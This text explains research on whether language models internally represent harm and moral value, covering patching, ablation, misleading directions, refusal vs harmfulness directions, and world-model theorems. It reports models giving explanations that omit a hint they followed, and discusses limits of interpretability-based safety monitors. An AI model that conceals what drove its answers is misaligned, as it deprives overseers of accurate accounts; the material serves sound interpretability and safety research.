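An effect on the output is still weak evidence, because almost any edit to a network changes something. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For three of the four models in the study, at most 1.8% of explanations mentioned the hint. These results leave open whether the explanations depended on the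 hint anyway.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that editing one model's hidden state did not establish that the model used a hint about which answer an expert had named. A direction in the hidden state predicted the hint almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and editing the state along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction of similar shape. But when Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with the hints' labels scrambled, so that the resulting direction could not reflect which answer the expert had named, this direction produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Most of the original effect therefore had little to do with the content of the hint, and comparison with the random direction alone would not have revealed this. The model could still use the hint through an untested route.

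### Opening up C and D

We can run the removal test on the factory controllers by holding one part at "off" and showing the controller an injured worker and then a trapped one:

| Part held off | Worker injured only | Worker trapped only |
|---|---|---|
| D's harm state | No output | No output |
| D's injury detector | No output | Stops and calls |
| C's injury detector | No output | Stops and calls |
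| C's entrapment detector | Stops and calls | No output |
| C's stop signal | Calls only | Calls only |

Removing D's harm state eliminates both outputs for both kinds of harm, whereas removing either detector in C leaves the response to the other kind of harm intact.

The tester has to find the right part, however. A tester who found only D's injury detector would get the same result as in C. C's stop signal could also mislead a tester who watched only the machine, because removing it affects the response to both kinds of harm, as removing a harm state would. The call for help shows that the signal is only a command to the machine. Removing too much is also a mistake, because holding both of C's detectors off eliminates every response and makes C look like D.

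Patching gives a sharper test when the base run has an injured worker and the source run has a trapped one. Both runs involve harm, so copying a harm state from the source to the base should make no difference, and in D it doesn't. In C, the injury detector is off in the source run, so copying its reading switches it off in the base run, where the entrapment detector is already off. The machine then keeps running and nobody gets a call, despite the injury. The test for responding to a value has a "stay" half, and this patch applies it to an internal state.

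### Do moral judgements have a part of their own?

A language model's parts have no labels, so researchers have to search for parts that change its moral answers and then work out what those parts respond to. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini test whether such parts respond to moral content, to judgements by any norm, or to the word "morally".

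They wrote minimal pairs of short phrases to separate these readings. Five annotators, who did not know what the researchers intended each pair to show, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs whose ratings confirmed the intended category:

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Other norms (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics, evidence) | 107 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
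| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2.

The researchers showed these phrases to 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase appeared twice, once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone. The score was the probability that the next word would be one of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the probability that it would be one of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong".

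The researchers searched among attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran the worse version of a pair, copied in one head's output from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. They had picked out ten heads in each model using an earlier set of moral pairs.

Simply comparing the size of these effects would have been misleading. Nearly every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on the original descriptive controls, so in one small model 442 of the 512 heads passed a test for being especially "moral". Liga, Yu and Magnini therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

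share of head *k* = |effect of head *k*| / sum of |effect| over all heads.

If every head has twice as large an effect on one pair as on another, the shares stay the same. The three readings make different predictions about these shares:

| What the ten heads respond to | Prompt with "morally" | Prompt without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger share for moral pairs than for other norms | Larger share for moral pairs than for other norms |
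| Judgements by any norm | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| The word "morally" | Equal shares | Little share for any pair |

When the word "morally" was present, the heads' share was the same for moral pairs as for other norms (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), a difference the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as too small to matter. The heads' share without the word was still four to five times that of ten random heads. These results best fit a general response to norms.

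The models also relied on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, removing the heads reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by a median of 23%, and by 28% for other norms. The researchers then tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of test cases. One acceptable scenario was "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people". Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

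In this respect the models resemble D more than C. If they used separate heads to judge cruelty and bad manners, removing the heads that the researchers had found using moral pairs should have damaged judgements about manners much less. But the shared heads are used for far more than moral value. A factory controller built this way would use the same parts for injured workers, untidy benches and badly planned shifts. The researchers also tried 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt left out "morally", the heads accounted for the same share in these pairs as in pairs about norms.

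We are also unsure whether the heads respond to value or to something correlated with it. "Comforting" and "winning" are pleasant words, while "mocking" and "losing" are unpleasant, so heads that responded to a phrase's emotional tone could respond in the same way to phrases about morals, manners and raffles.

The effect of removing the heads also depends on the form of the output. When the models had to choose between the two versions by answering "A" or "B", removing the heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but this reduction was larger than that from removing any random set of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In the other models, the heads may mainly help to produce approving and disapproving words, much as C's stop signal controls only the machine.

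Liga, Yu and Magnini also examined features, which are directions that a second network learns when it has to rebuild hidden states from a small number of components at a time. They selected features that separated moral from neutral prompts, and most of these turned out to follow the word "morally". In one group of 91 features, average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompt ended in "morally". Anyone who had labelled these "moral features" would have made the same mistake as someone who takes a vest detector for a harm detector. (The features captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models could still hold moral information that the features miss.)

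The models have information about which standard applies. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time. A linear classifier also identified the standard from the output of the ten located heads with a median accuracy of 83%, but it did equally well on ten random heads. The located heads also contributed the same share to the answer whatever the standard was. Information can evidently be easy to read from a component without affecting how much that component contributes to the answer.

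In eight of the smaller models, researchers removed or exchanged the direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this lowered the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and lowered it less or not at all for other pairs. So these models seem to use the moral category a little, though other directions might carry more of it.

The researchers wrote pairs that differed only in who bore the consequences, such as leaving a child's seatbelt unfastened or one's own. The models' preference was stronger for the version that affected others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and weaker in none. None of the components the researchers identified explained much of this difference. All of these results come from fairly small models completing sentences, so they may not apply to chatbots in conversation.

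### Harmfulness and refusal

A chatbot's refusal, like C's stop signal, is an output that usually accompanies harm but doesn't represent it. Earlier researchers had found a direction in hidden states that controls refusal, and many assumed it also represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

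To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, the researchers used harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. At the end of the user's request, the hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few formatting symbols later, at the end of the whole prompt, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier position by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They calculated a refusal direction at the later position in a similar way.

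Adding either direction to the hidden states for harmless requests could make the models refuse. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which a model should answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests (such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room) pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The experiment works for the same reason that the call for help exposes C's stop signal. It includes an output that a harm state and a refusal command should affect differently.

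This is good evidence that the models have information about harmfulness that does more than trigger refusals. It doesn't show that they have a single harm state, because subtracting averages would find a "harm direction" in C as well. C's detector readings average (⅔, ⅔) across workers who are injured, trapped or both, and are (0, 0) for an unharmed worker. If each wire in C carries a signal when its detector's reading is above 0.5, adding the difference to C's state for an unharmed worker turns on both outputs. A better test would calculate the direction from injuries alone and remove it when a worker is trapped, which would stop D from responding but not C.

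Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than the refusal directions did. The models may have several overlapping states for different harms, which would put them between C and D.

### Directions that mislead

Researchers often find a direction *d* by training. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts *d* until patching along it changes the network's output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

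Suppose D also has a warning lamp that lights up when there is harm but isn't connected to the outputs, and a spare switch that would stop the machine but that nothing ever turns on. Patching either one alone does nothing, because the lamp is disconnected and the switch is off in both runs. But patching along a direction that mixes the two can turn the lamp's variation into a change in the switch, which stops the machine.

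Makelov and colleagues give a small network in which one can check this by hand. It turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and calculates its output as

0 × (first number) + 2 × (second number) + 1 × (third number) = *x*.

The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is normally 0, so only the third carries the input to the output. A base input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching along *d* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) changes the base state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the third number has not changed.

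They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model that supplies "Mary" when a sentence about Mary and John ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". They patched information about the order of the names and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. Earlier research suggested that one layer component played no significant part. Patching all of that component raised the preference by 8%, the opposite of the expected effect, but patching a single learned direction within it lowered the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction with no connection to the output, the fall shrank to 13.5%. The removal should have made little difference if the model really used that direction.

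Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the three-number network, because under another choice of coordinates the misleading direction becomes the one the network uses to produce its output. They argue that in a real network this redescription would have to mix numbers from different components, which is much less natural. Wu and colleagues dispute their interpretation.

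Patching can overstate a direction's effect even when the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's main hidden state that further experiments suggested the model does use. Patching it had an effect of 140.7%, while patching the whole state, which includes that direction, had an effect of 123.6%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that when a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If patching the whole state moves the output by 10 points and patching one part moves it by 14, patching the rest must move it back by about 4. A search that rewards larger effects will favour parts whose effect exceeds that of the whole. On one benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as patching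 the whole state. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the search aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

As a remedy, they propose comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. This comparison would have revealed a problem with GPT-2's unimportant component, where patching the whole state gave −8%.

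### Backup components

Removing a state can also lead to the opposite mistake, where the tester misses a state that the system uses. Makelov and colleagues cite research by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when researchers remove a component of a large language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over. If D had a second harm state that switched on only when the first was inactive, removing the first would change neither output. The tester might conclude that the first state did nothing, even though it had been producing both outputs.

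It also helps to turn on the first harm state while nobody is hurt. Both outputs then come on, and the backup can't mask this. Removing both harm states would also work, but only if the tester knew which two parts to remove, and a network with 500 heads has 124,750 possible pairs. If later components made up for part of the loss when Liga, Yu and Magnini's ten heads were removed, the effect of removing them could also look too small.

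### The right output by the wrong route

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a mechanism that never operates in ordinary runs. Suppose D's harm state is always 0 or 1, and a tester sets it to 5. The resulting surge trips a fuse, which produces the outputs the tester predicted by cutting the power and alerting the emergency services.

Researchers call this pernicious divergence, in contrast to harmless divergence, where an edit takes the state outside its natural range without affecting the rest of the network. Nobody knows in advance which kind an edit to a real network will produce, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models that became active only above a threshold. They set each threshold just above the highest level that any of their prompts produced, so the pathways stayed inactive in ordinary runs. After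 an intervention, they could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed back. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions on tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she".

One check is to measure how far the edited state is from the network's normal states. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interventions that succeeded through planted pathways tended to produce states closer to normal than the genuine successes did.

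Trained searches were especially likely to find the planted pathways. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that pushed individual units out of their normal range. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways.

Their proposed remedy forces units downstream of the edit back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In D, this would mean repeating the experiment with the fuse held shut. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. But when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases, so the problem is still open.

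Among models that nobody had tampered with, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and two Pythia models depended on units outside their normal range. In a Qwen model, also untampered with, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. These figures don't include unusual combinations of normal values, which the method often misses. Copying a whole state from an ordinary run at least guarantees that the network can be in that state, but adding a direction, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't.

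### Mappings that fit anything

A network might store information about harm in a complicated pattern that no single direction captures. A tester can allow for this by using a more flexible mapping between hidden states and the variable "harm". Causal abstraction permits such mappings because it only requires interventions on the network to give results that match those of interventions on a simpler model containing that variable.

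In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complex the mapping between hidden states and the algorithm's variables can be. As a rough illustration, suppose that a network gives every camera image a different hidden state, and that it has hidden states leading to each possible output. A tester can then write an enormous lookup table of which states count as "harm" and which state to insert when the algorithm requires a particular result. Every intervention will give the right answer, even though all of the knowledge about harm is in the table.

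Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were still random. On the task with Mary and John, a flexible mapping matched the intended algorithm on 100% of interventions. It also worked on small trained models that couldn't do the task.

The result also affects the comparison between C and D. If a tester may combine C's two detectors with "or" and always changes both together, the tester will find a harm variable in C. So we can say that D has a harm state and C doesn't only if we limit what the tester may combine. In the factory this limit isn't arbitrary, because D performs the "or" itself and sends the result to both outputs, while in C the tester performs it. In a network with billions of connections, it is much harder to tell whether the network or the mapping performs the computation.

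Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which reduces the risk of a mapping that can fit anything but could miss information that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear representations, but nobody has found a causal variable in that form in a pretrained large language model. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for now, although researchers who mostly look for linear representations are unlikely to find other kinds.

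The experiment with random models also suggests running the same search on an untrained copy of the network as a control. If the search finds a mapping that fits equally well there, the fit shows nothing about what the network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A simple mapping that works only after training is therefore much better evidence than a perfect score.

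### Monitoring without a full explanation

Developers must decide how much to rely on these tools before such problems are solved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely in terms of their parts and towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading what they write. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

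A monitor only has to detect harm, which requires less than showing that the system responds to a value, because the monitor can use information that the system never uses. Zhao and colleagues built one from their harmfulness direction, and it generally did about as well as a dedicated safety classifier, or better. Such a monitor can still respond to a cue rather than to harm, as the features that responded to the word "morally" did. Before relying on one in the factory, the manager should test it on a case where an injured worker isn't wearing a vest.

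## Can wide responsiveness to a value exist without a representation of it?

Controller C works without a harm state, but in its factory only two kinds of harm can occur. Outside the factory, people can be burned, swindled, humiliated or given the wrong medicine, and nobody has a complete list of harms. Could a system like C, with no internal representation of harm, respond well to this open-ended range?

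### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine which suggests that a system could respond widely to a value without representing it. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the conversation so far and prints its next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence.

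A similar table for harm could list each combination of features with the right response beside it. If every entry is correct, the table passes both halves of the test for responding to a value. But each entry covers a single situation and has no connection to the others, so nothing in the table represents harm in general.

A lookup table would have to be very large to cover every case. Twenty yes/no features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and each further feature doubles the number. A learner that only stored 10,000 training examples would have filled less than 1% of the table and would have to guess the rest. If it guessed by tossing a coin, its chance of getting 20 unseen cases right would be one in 1,048,576. So a system that learns from 10,000 examples and then handles hundreds of unfamiliar combinations correctly almost certainly isn't a lookup table.

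That conclusion depends on how the system came about. Someone could take a controller that has a harm state, run it on all 1,048,576 situations, and copy its answers into a table. The table would behave identically without having a harm state. So good behaviour over any finite range of cases can't prove that a system represents harm unless we also know something about the system's size or history.

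C's design is also far smaller than a table. With 20 kinds of harm and two outputs, C would need 20 detectors and 40 wires. D would need 22 wires, 20 into its harm state and two out. With 1,000 kinds of harm and 50 outputs, C would need 50,000 wires and D would need 1,050. This difference is a reason to expect something like D in a large system, but 50,000 connections is still few for a modern network.

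A more serious problem for C is that features interact. A cut is usually harmful, but a surgeon's cut usually isn't if the patient needs the operation and agreed to it. A direct connection from a cut detector to an alarm would set off the alarm in every operating theatre. C could avoid this only by working out separately, for each output, whether the cut is harmful. With 50 outputs, the system would have to learn the exception for surgery 50 times. We would then expect uneven behaviour, such as a chatbot that recognises a swindle when a user asks about one but not when it is writing sales letters.

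### Do harms have anything in common?

A system can learn to respond to harm from a limited number of examples only if harms follow a pattern. If the labels on the 1,048,576 situations were random, knowing 10,000 of them would reveal nothing about the others. If harm is instead present whenever a situation has at least one of certain features, the system needs only 20 yes/no answers to learn which of the 20 features count.

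The philosopher John McDowell argued that things that share a value need not share any natural pattern. Supervenience doesn't rule this out, since very different natural features can fix the same value. A cruel joke and a cruel silence may share nothing that we could describe without evaluative words. On McDowell's view, a person who didn't understand the point of calling things cruel might be unable to recognize new cases, however many examples they had seen.

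Others infer that moral skill cannot be codified, meaning that no finite set of rules captures it. *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) applies this to machines, drawing on McDowell and other philosophers. If a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and he refuses, whether it should tell his family depends on whether he can still make his own decisions and whether his relatives are concerned or overbearing. A programmer could add a rule about "appropriate concern", but concern can show in a tone of voice, in how often people visit and in countless other ways, so the rule would need further rules. Martha Nussbaum, whom Graff discusses, adds that what we owe a friend can depend on a shared history that will never occur again.

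Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in a 2000 paper that people learn words such as "cruel" from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. If the examples shared no natural pattern, this would be inexplicable, so people must have learned one. The pattern may be too complicated for anybody to state, just as most people can't state the rules of grammar they follow.

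McDowell's defenders can answer that people respond to cruelty itself, which is a pattern only for those who share certain concerns. This answer is harder to give for a network, because all its inputs are numbers describing pixels, sounds or words. Whatever it computes from them is a natural pattern in at least a thin sense, and the trained weights are a finite procedure for computing it. If a network classified every case of cruelty correctly, its weights would codify cruelty. Someone who thinks codification is impossible therefore has to predict that every network will eventually misclassify some case. But a human brain is also a finite physical system, so the same reasoning would seem to apply to people.

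We think the reply establishes less about representation than it might seem to. C has picked up the pattern "injured or trapped" without having a state that represents it. And the pattern in a network's weights could consist of millions of special cases that nobody would call a similarity between harms.

### What the two views predict for a network

| | If harms share no natural pattern | If learners latch on to a natural pattern |
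|---|---|---|
| New examples of familiar harms | Often right | Right |
| Kinds of harm absent from training | Often wrong, in ways people find bizarre | Often right, once training is varied enough |
| Likely internal states | Many separate ones | Something shared, perhaps spread over many units |

Graff expects the kind of failure in the first column. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, as the factory's training data did. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that people nevertheless continue patterns in the same way, and Graff attributes this to a shared biology and upbringing, which networks lack. Image classifiers provide some evidence, since a network that recognises a panda in a photograph can label it a gibbon after a change too small for people to care about. Graff accepts that a network might do the right thing often enough, but argues that we would have little reason to trust it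 with the next case.

Part of this argument is out of date. Graff objects that a network's training consists of bare labels, and that nobody can ask it to imagine another person's point of view or explain to it why an act was wrong. People can now do both with chatbots, which have also learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who share the relevant upbringing. A chatbot's reply to a correction doesn't prove that it will do better next time, but researchers can test how it behaves in later cases.

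A better experiment would leave a whole kind of harm out of training. Suppose a network learns to stop a machine for cuts, burns and crushed fingers, and then also stops it for electric shocks. A network built like C might have a detector for shocks, but training would not have rewarded connecting that detector to the stop switch. Stopping for shocks would therefore suggest that different harms share a state inside the network.

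That state might still register something other than harm. If every injured worker screams, a scream detector would also respond to electric shocks. The tester would have to use victims who don't scream, and should also check that removing the shared state stops the response to every kind of harm. It is hard to keep any kind of harm out of a language model's training data, since the text probably describes most kinds and calls them harmful.

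### Good regulators

Several theorems appear to settle the question by proving that any sufficiently successful system must contain a model of its surroundings. The best known is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment insofar as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive efficiently.

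In their setup, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator responds with *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. For a thermostat, *S* could be the weather, *R* the heating and *Z* the temperature of the room. Regulation is successful when the outcome is as predictable as possible, which means that its entropy

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

is as low as it can be. The theorem holds that the simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so that *R* is a function of *S*.

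To prove this, suppose that in one kind of weather the thermostat sometimes chooses a setting that gives 20°C and sometimes one that gives 15°C. Always choosing the setting whose outcome is more likely overall would lower the entropy, so the best possible regulator never mixes different outcomes in the same state. For example, if there are three equally common kinds of weather, and the thermostat achieves 20°C in two of them but is equally likely to give 20°C or 15°C in the third, the outcomes have probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6 and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Always choosing 20°C reduces it to 0. If two settings produce the same temperature, choosing between them at random does no harm but adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

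Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". But *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator can meet all the conditions while doing the same thing in every state. In the factory, a controller that always stops the machine makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it would count as a model of the factory despite ignoring it. Predictable outcomes also needn't be good. If a thermostat reliably heated the room to 350°F, the room's temperature would have low entropy too. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

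Even where they do hold, the theorem can't distinguish C from D. Both apply the same function to the worker's condition, so either both are models or neither is. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) is explicit about this limit in a newer result. It proves that a system regulates successfully if and only if we can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. We don't have to interpret it that way, and a simpler interpretation may be more useful. This is close to Dennett's view of belief, which gave us little reason to distinguish C from D.

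### Agents that cope with many shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more demanding theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes one decision, and its success depends on that decision and on variables in its environment. An experimenter changes the environment through interventions on single variables, or random mixtures of such interventions, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct how all the variables that affect its success cause one another.

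A simplified case shows how. Suppose running the factory machine with a hand inside costs 10 points, stopping it costs 2, and the controller can't see inside. With the guard on, no hand can get in. With the guard off, there is a hand inside with an unknown probability *p*. The experimenter tells the controller that the guard will be off with probability *q*, and gradually raises *q*. Running then has an expected cost of 10*qp*, so the best controller switches from running to stopping when

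10*qp* = 2, or *p* = 0.2/*q*.

If the controller switches at *q* = 0.4, then *p* = 0.5, so the experimenter has learned how dangerous it is to remove the guard just by watching the controller's choices. The full proof uses many such switching points to recover every causal link and its strength.

The result also holds approximately for agents whose decisions fall slightly short of the best. The errors in the reconstructed model are then roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. There are exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely results vary but not their average, but these require finely tuned environments. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its success, which excludes most robots, but they expect the result to extend to such cases.

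The strongest assumption is that the agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable. Suppose a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. If she still makes nearly perfect decisions after learning what the treatment does, she must know a good deal about how diseases and symptoms are connected. Few systems have been shown to cope with anything close to this range of interventions. The tests that moved a coin or changed the workers' uniforms altered only one or two variables.

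### Agents that reach many-step goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state exactly and can get from any state to any other. It receives instructions such as "reach the store room, then press the button, then come back". The number of steps in a goal is its depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

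The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a heavy door with probability 0.3. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must bet that it will open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and it succeeds if its bet is right. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best robot therefore bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. If we see it switch there, we can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 1,000 pushes, the range would be about a tenth of a percentage point wide.

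Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error in our estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the door example, a robot half as successful as the best possible robot (δ = 0.5) reveals the probability to within 0.092 if it can handle goals of depth 101, and to within 0.0092 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

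They also proved that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. All four factory controllers are agents of this kind, since each reacts to one camera image and plans nothing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a model in C or D.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below ½, and to agents that can't see the true state of the world. He also showed that a much smaller and simpler set of goals is enough for agents that don't act at random.

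The extension to hidden states covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, an odd consequence that Cifuentes discusses. Such an agent can do no better than wander at random after placing its bet, and it may reach its goal without being able to tell. But it still has to place the right bet, and its choice reveals the probabilities. The result no longer holds if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing then needs to know nothing about the world behind it.

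This matters for values because people can set goals about the world, such as "nobody gets hurt," or about observations, such as "the camera never shows anyone getting hurt." A controller could achieve the second goal in a factory full of blind spots without any information about what happens in them.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires success only on average across a set of tests and also treats each test as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.9. An agent that picks the wrong side a fraction *w* of the time has a win rate 89*w*% below the best possible. If its win rate is at most 5% below the best possible, it picks the wrong side at most 5.6% of the time, so it must have some internal basis for telling the two sides apart.

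The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose the camera shows the same empty floor on two afternoons, but on one of them a worker walked behind the machine a minute earlier and hasn't come out. If the controller's memory is the same on both afternoons, it will place the same bet on whether someone is back there, and it will do badly on at least one of them. A controller that does well across such cases must have a memory that distinguishes them. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

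### From a model of the world to a value

The theorems don't show that a system which protects people from harm in a wide enough range of situations must represent harm, because they apply to any agent that behaves well enough, whatever is inside it. Suppose we ran the best possible robot on every goal in some finite set and copied its choices into a lookup table. The table would give the same choices, so we could recover the same model of the world from it, yet no part of the table predicts anything or uses a prediction. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan, which in Harding's terms establishes information but not use.

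No one could build such a table for a world of realistic size, so a capable learned robot probably has internal states that it uses to predict what will happen. The theorems still fall short because their models are about causes. A robot could represent how guards, tired workers and fast machines affect the risk of crushed hands without grouping crushed hands with burns and fraud. A delivery robot with no interest in anyone's safety would need the same model if it could reach enough goals in the same factory.

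In these theorems, harm appears only in the goals, which people supply. Richens and colleagues define a goal as a set of states to reach, so "keep everyone safe" would be a list of the states in which everyone is safe. Richens and Everitt define it as a known function that assigns a score to each outcome. A robot given such a list needs no concept of harm, because someone has already separated the safe states from the harmful ones. If we instead give it the instruction in words, it has to work out which states are harmful. None of the theorems covers that ability, which is the one we wanted to explain.

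A perfect model of causes can leave open whether anyone was harmed. Suppose half of all patients survive an illness with a certain drug, and half survive without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. The survival rates are the same in both cases, but the drug harms people only in the second. Nayebi proves that a model recovered from an agent's choices doesn't generally settle such questions, because they concern what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. If harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, an agent could succeed at every goal in these theorems without the information needed to identify harm.

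One of Nayebi's results does point towards a single harm state. He considers an agent with a minimal memory, which keeps only the distinctions its bets require. If the only bet is whether an inspector will find that somebody behind the machine has come to harm, a minimal memory has two states, and injury and entrapment share one of them, as in D's design. But a successful agent's memory need not be minimal. C succeeds while keeping injury and entrapment apart, and training may leave many unnecessary distinctions in place.

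Whether harm is a single state also depends on the tasks. If the controller must bet on whether injured people will need an ambulance and whether trapped people will need cutting equipment, even a minimal memory has to separate the two. Harm is then a group of states, and the question is again whether the network groups them or the tester does. So we have most reason to expect something like D where many different harms call for the same response, as when a chatbot should refuse to help with a beating, a fraud or a poisoning.
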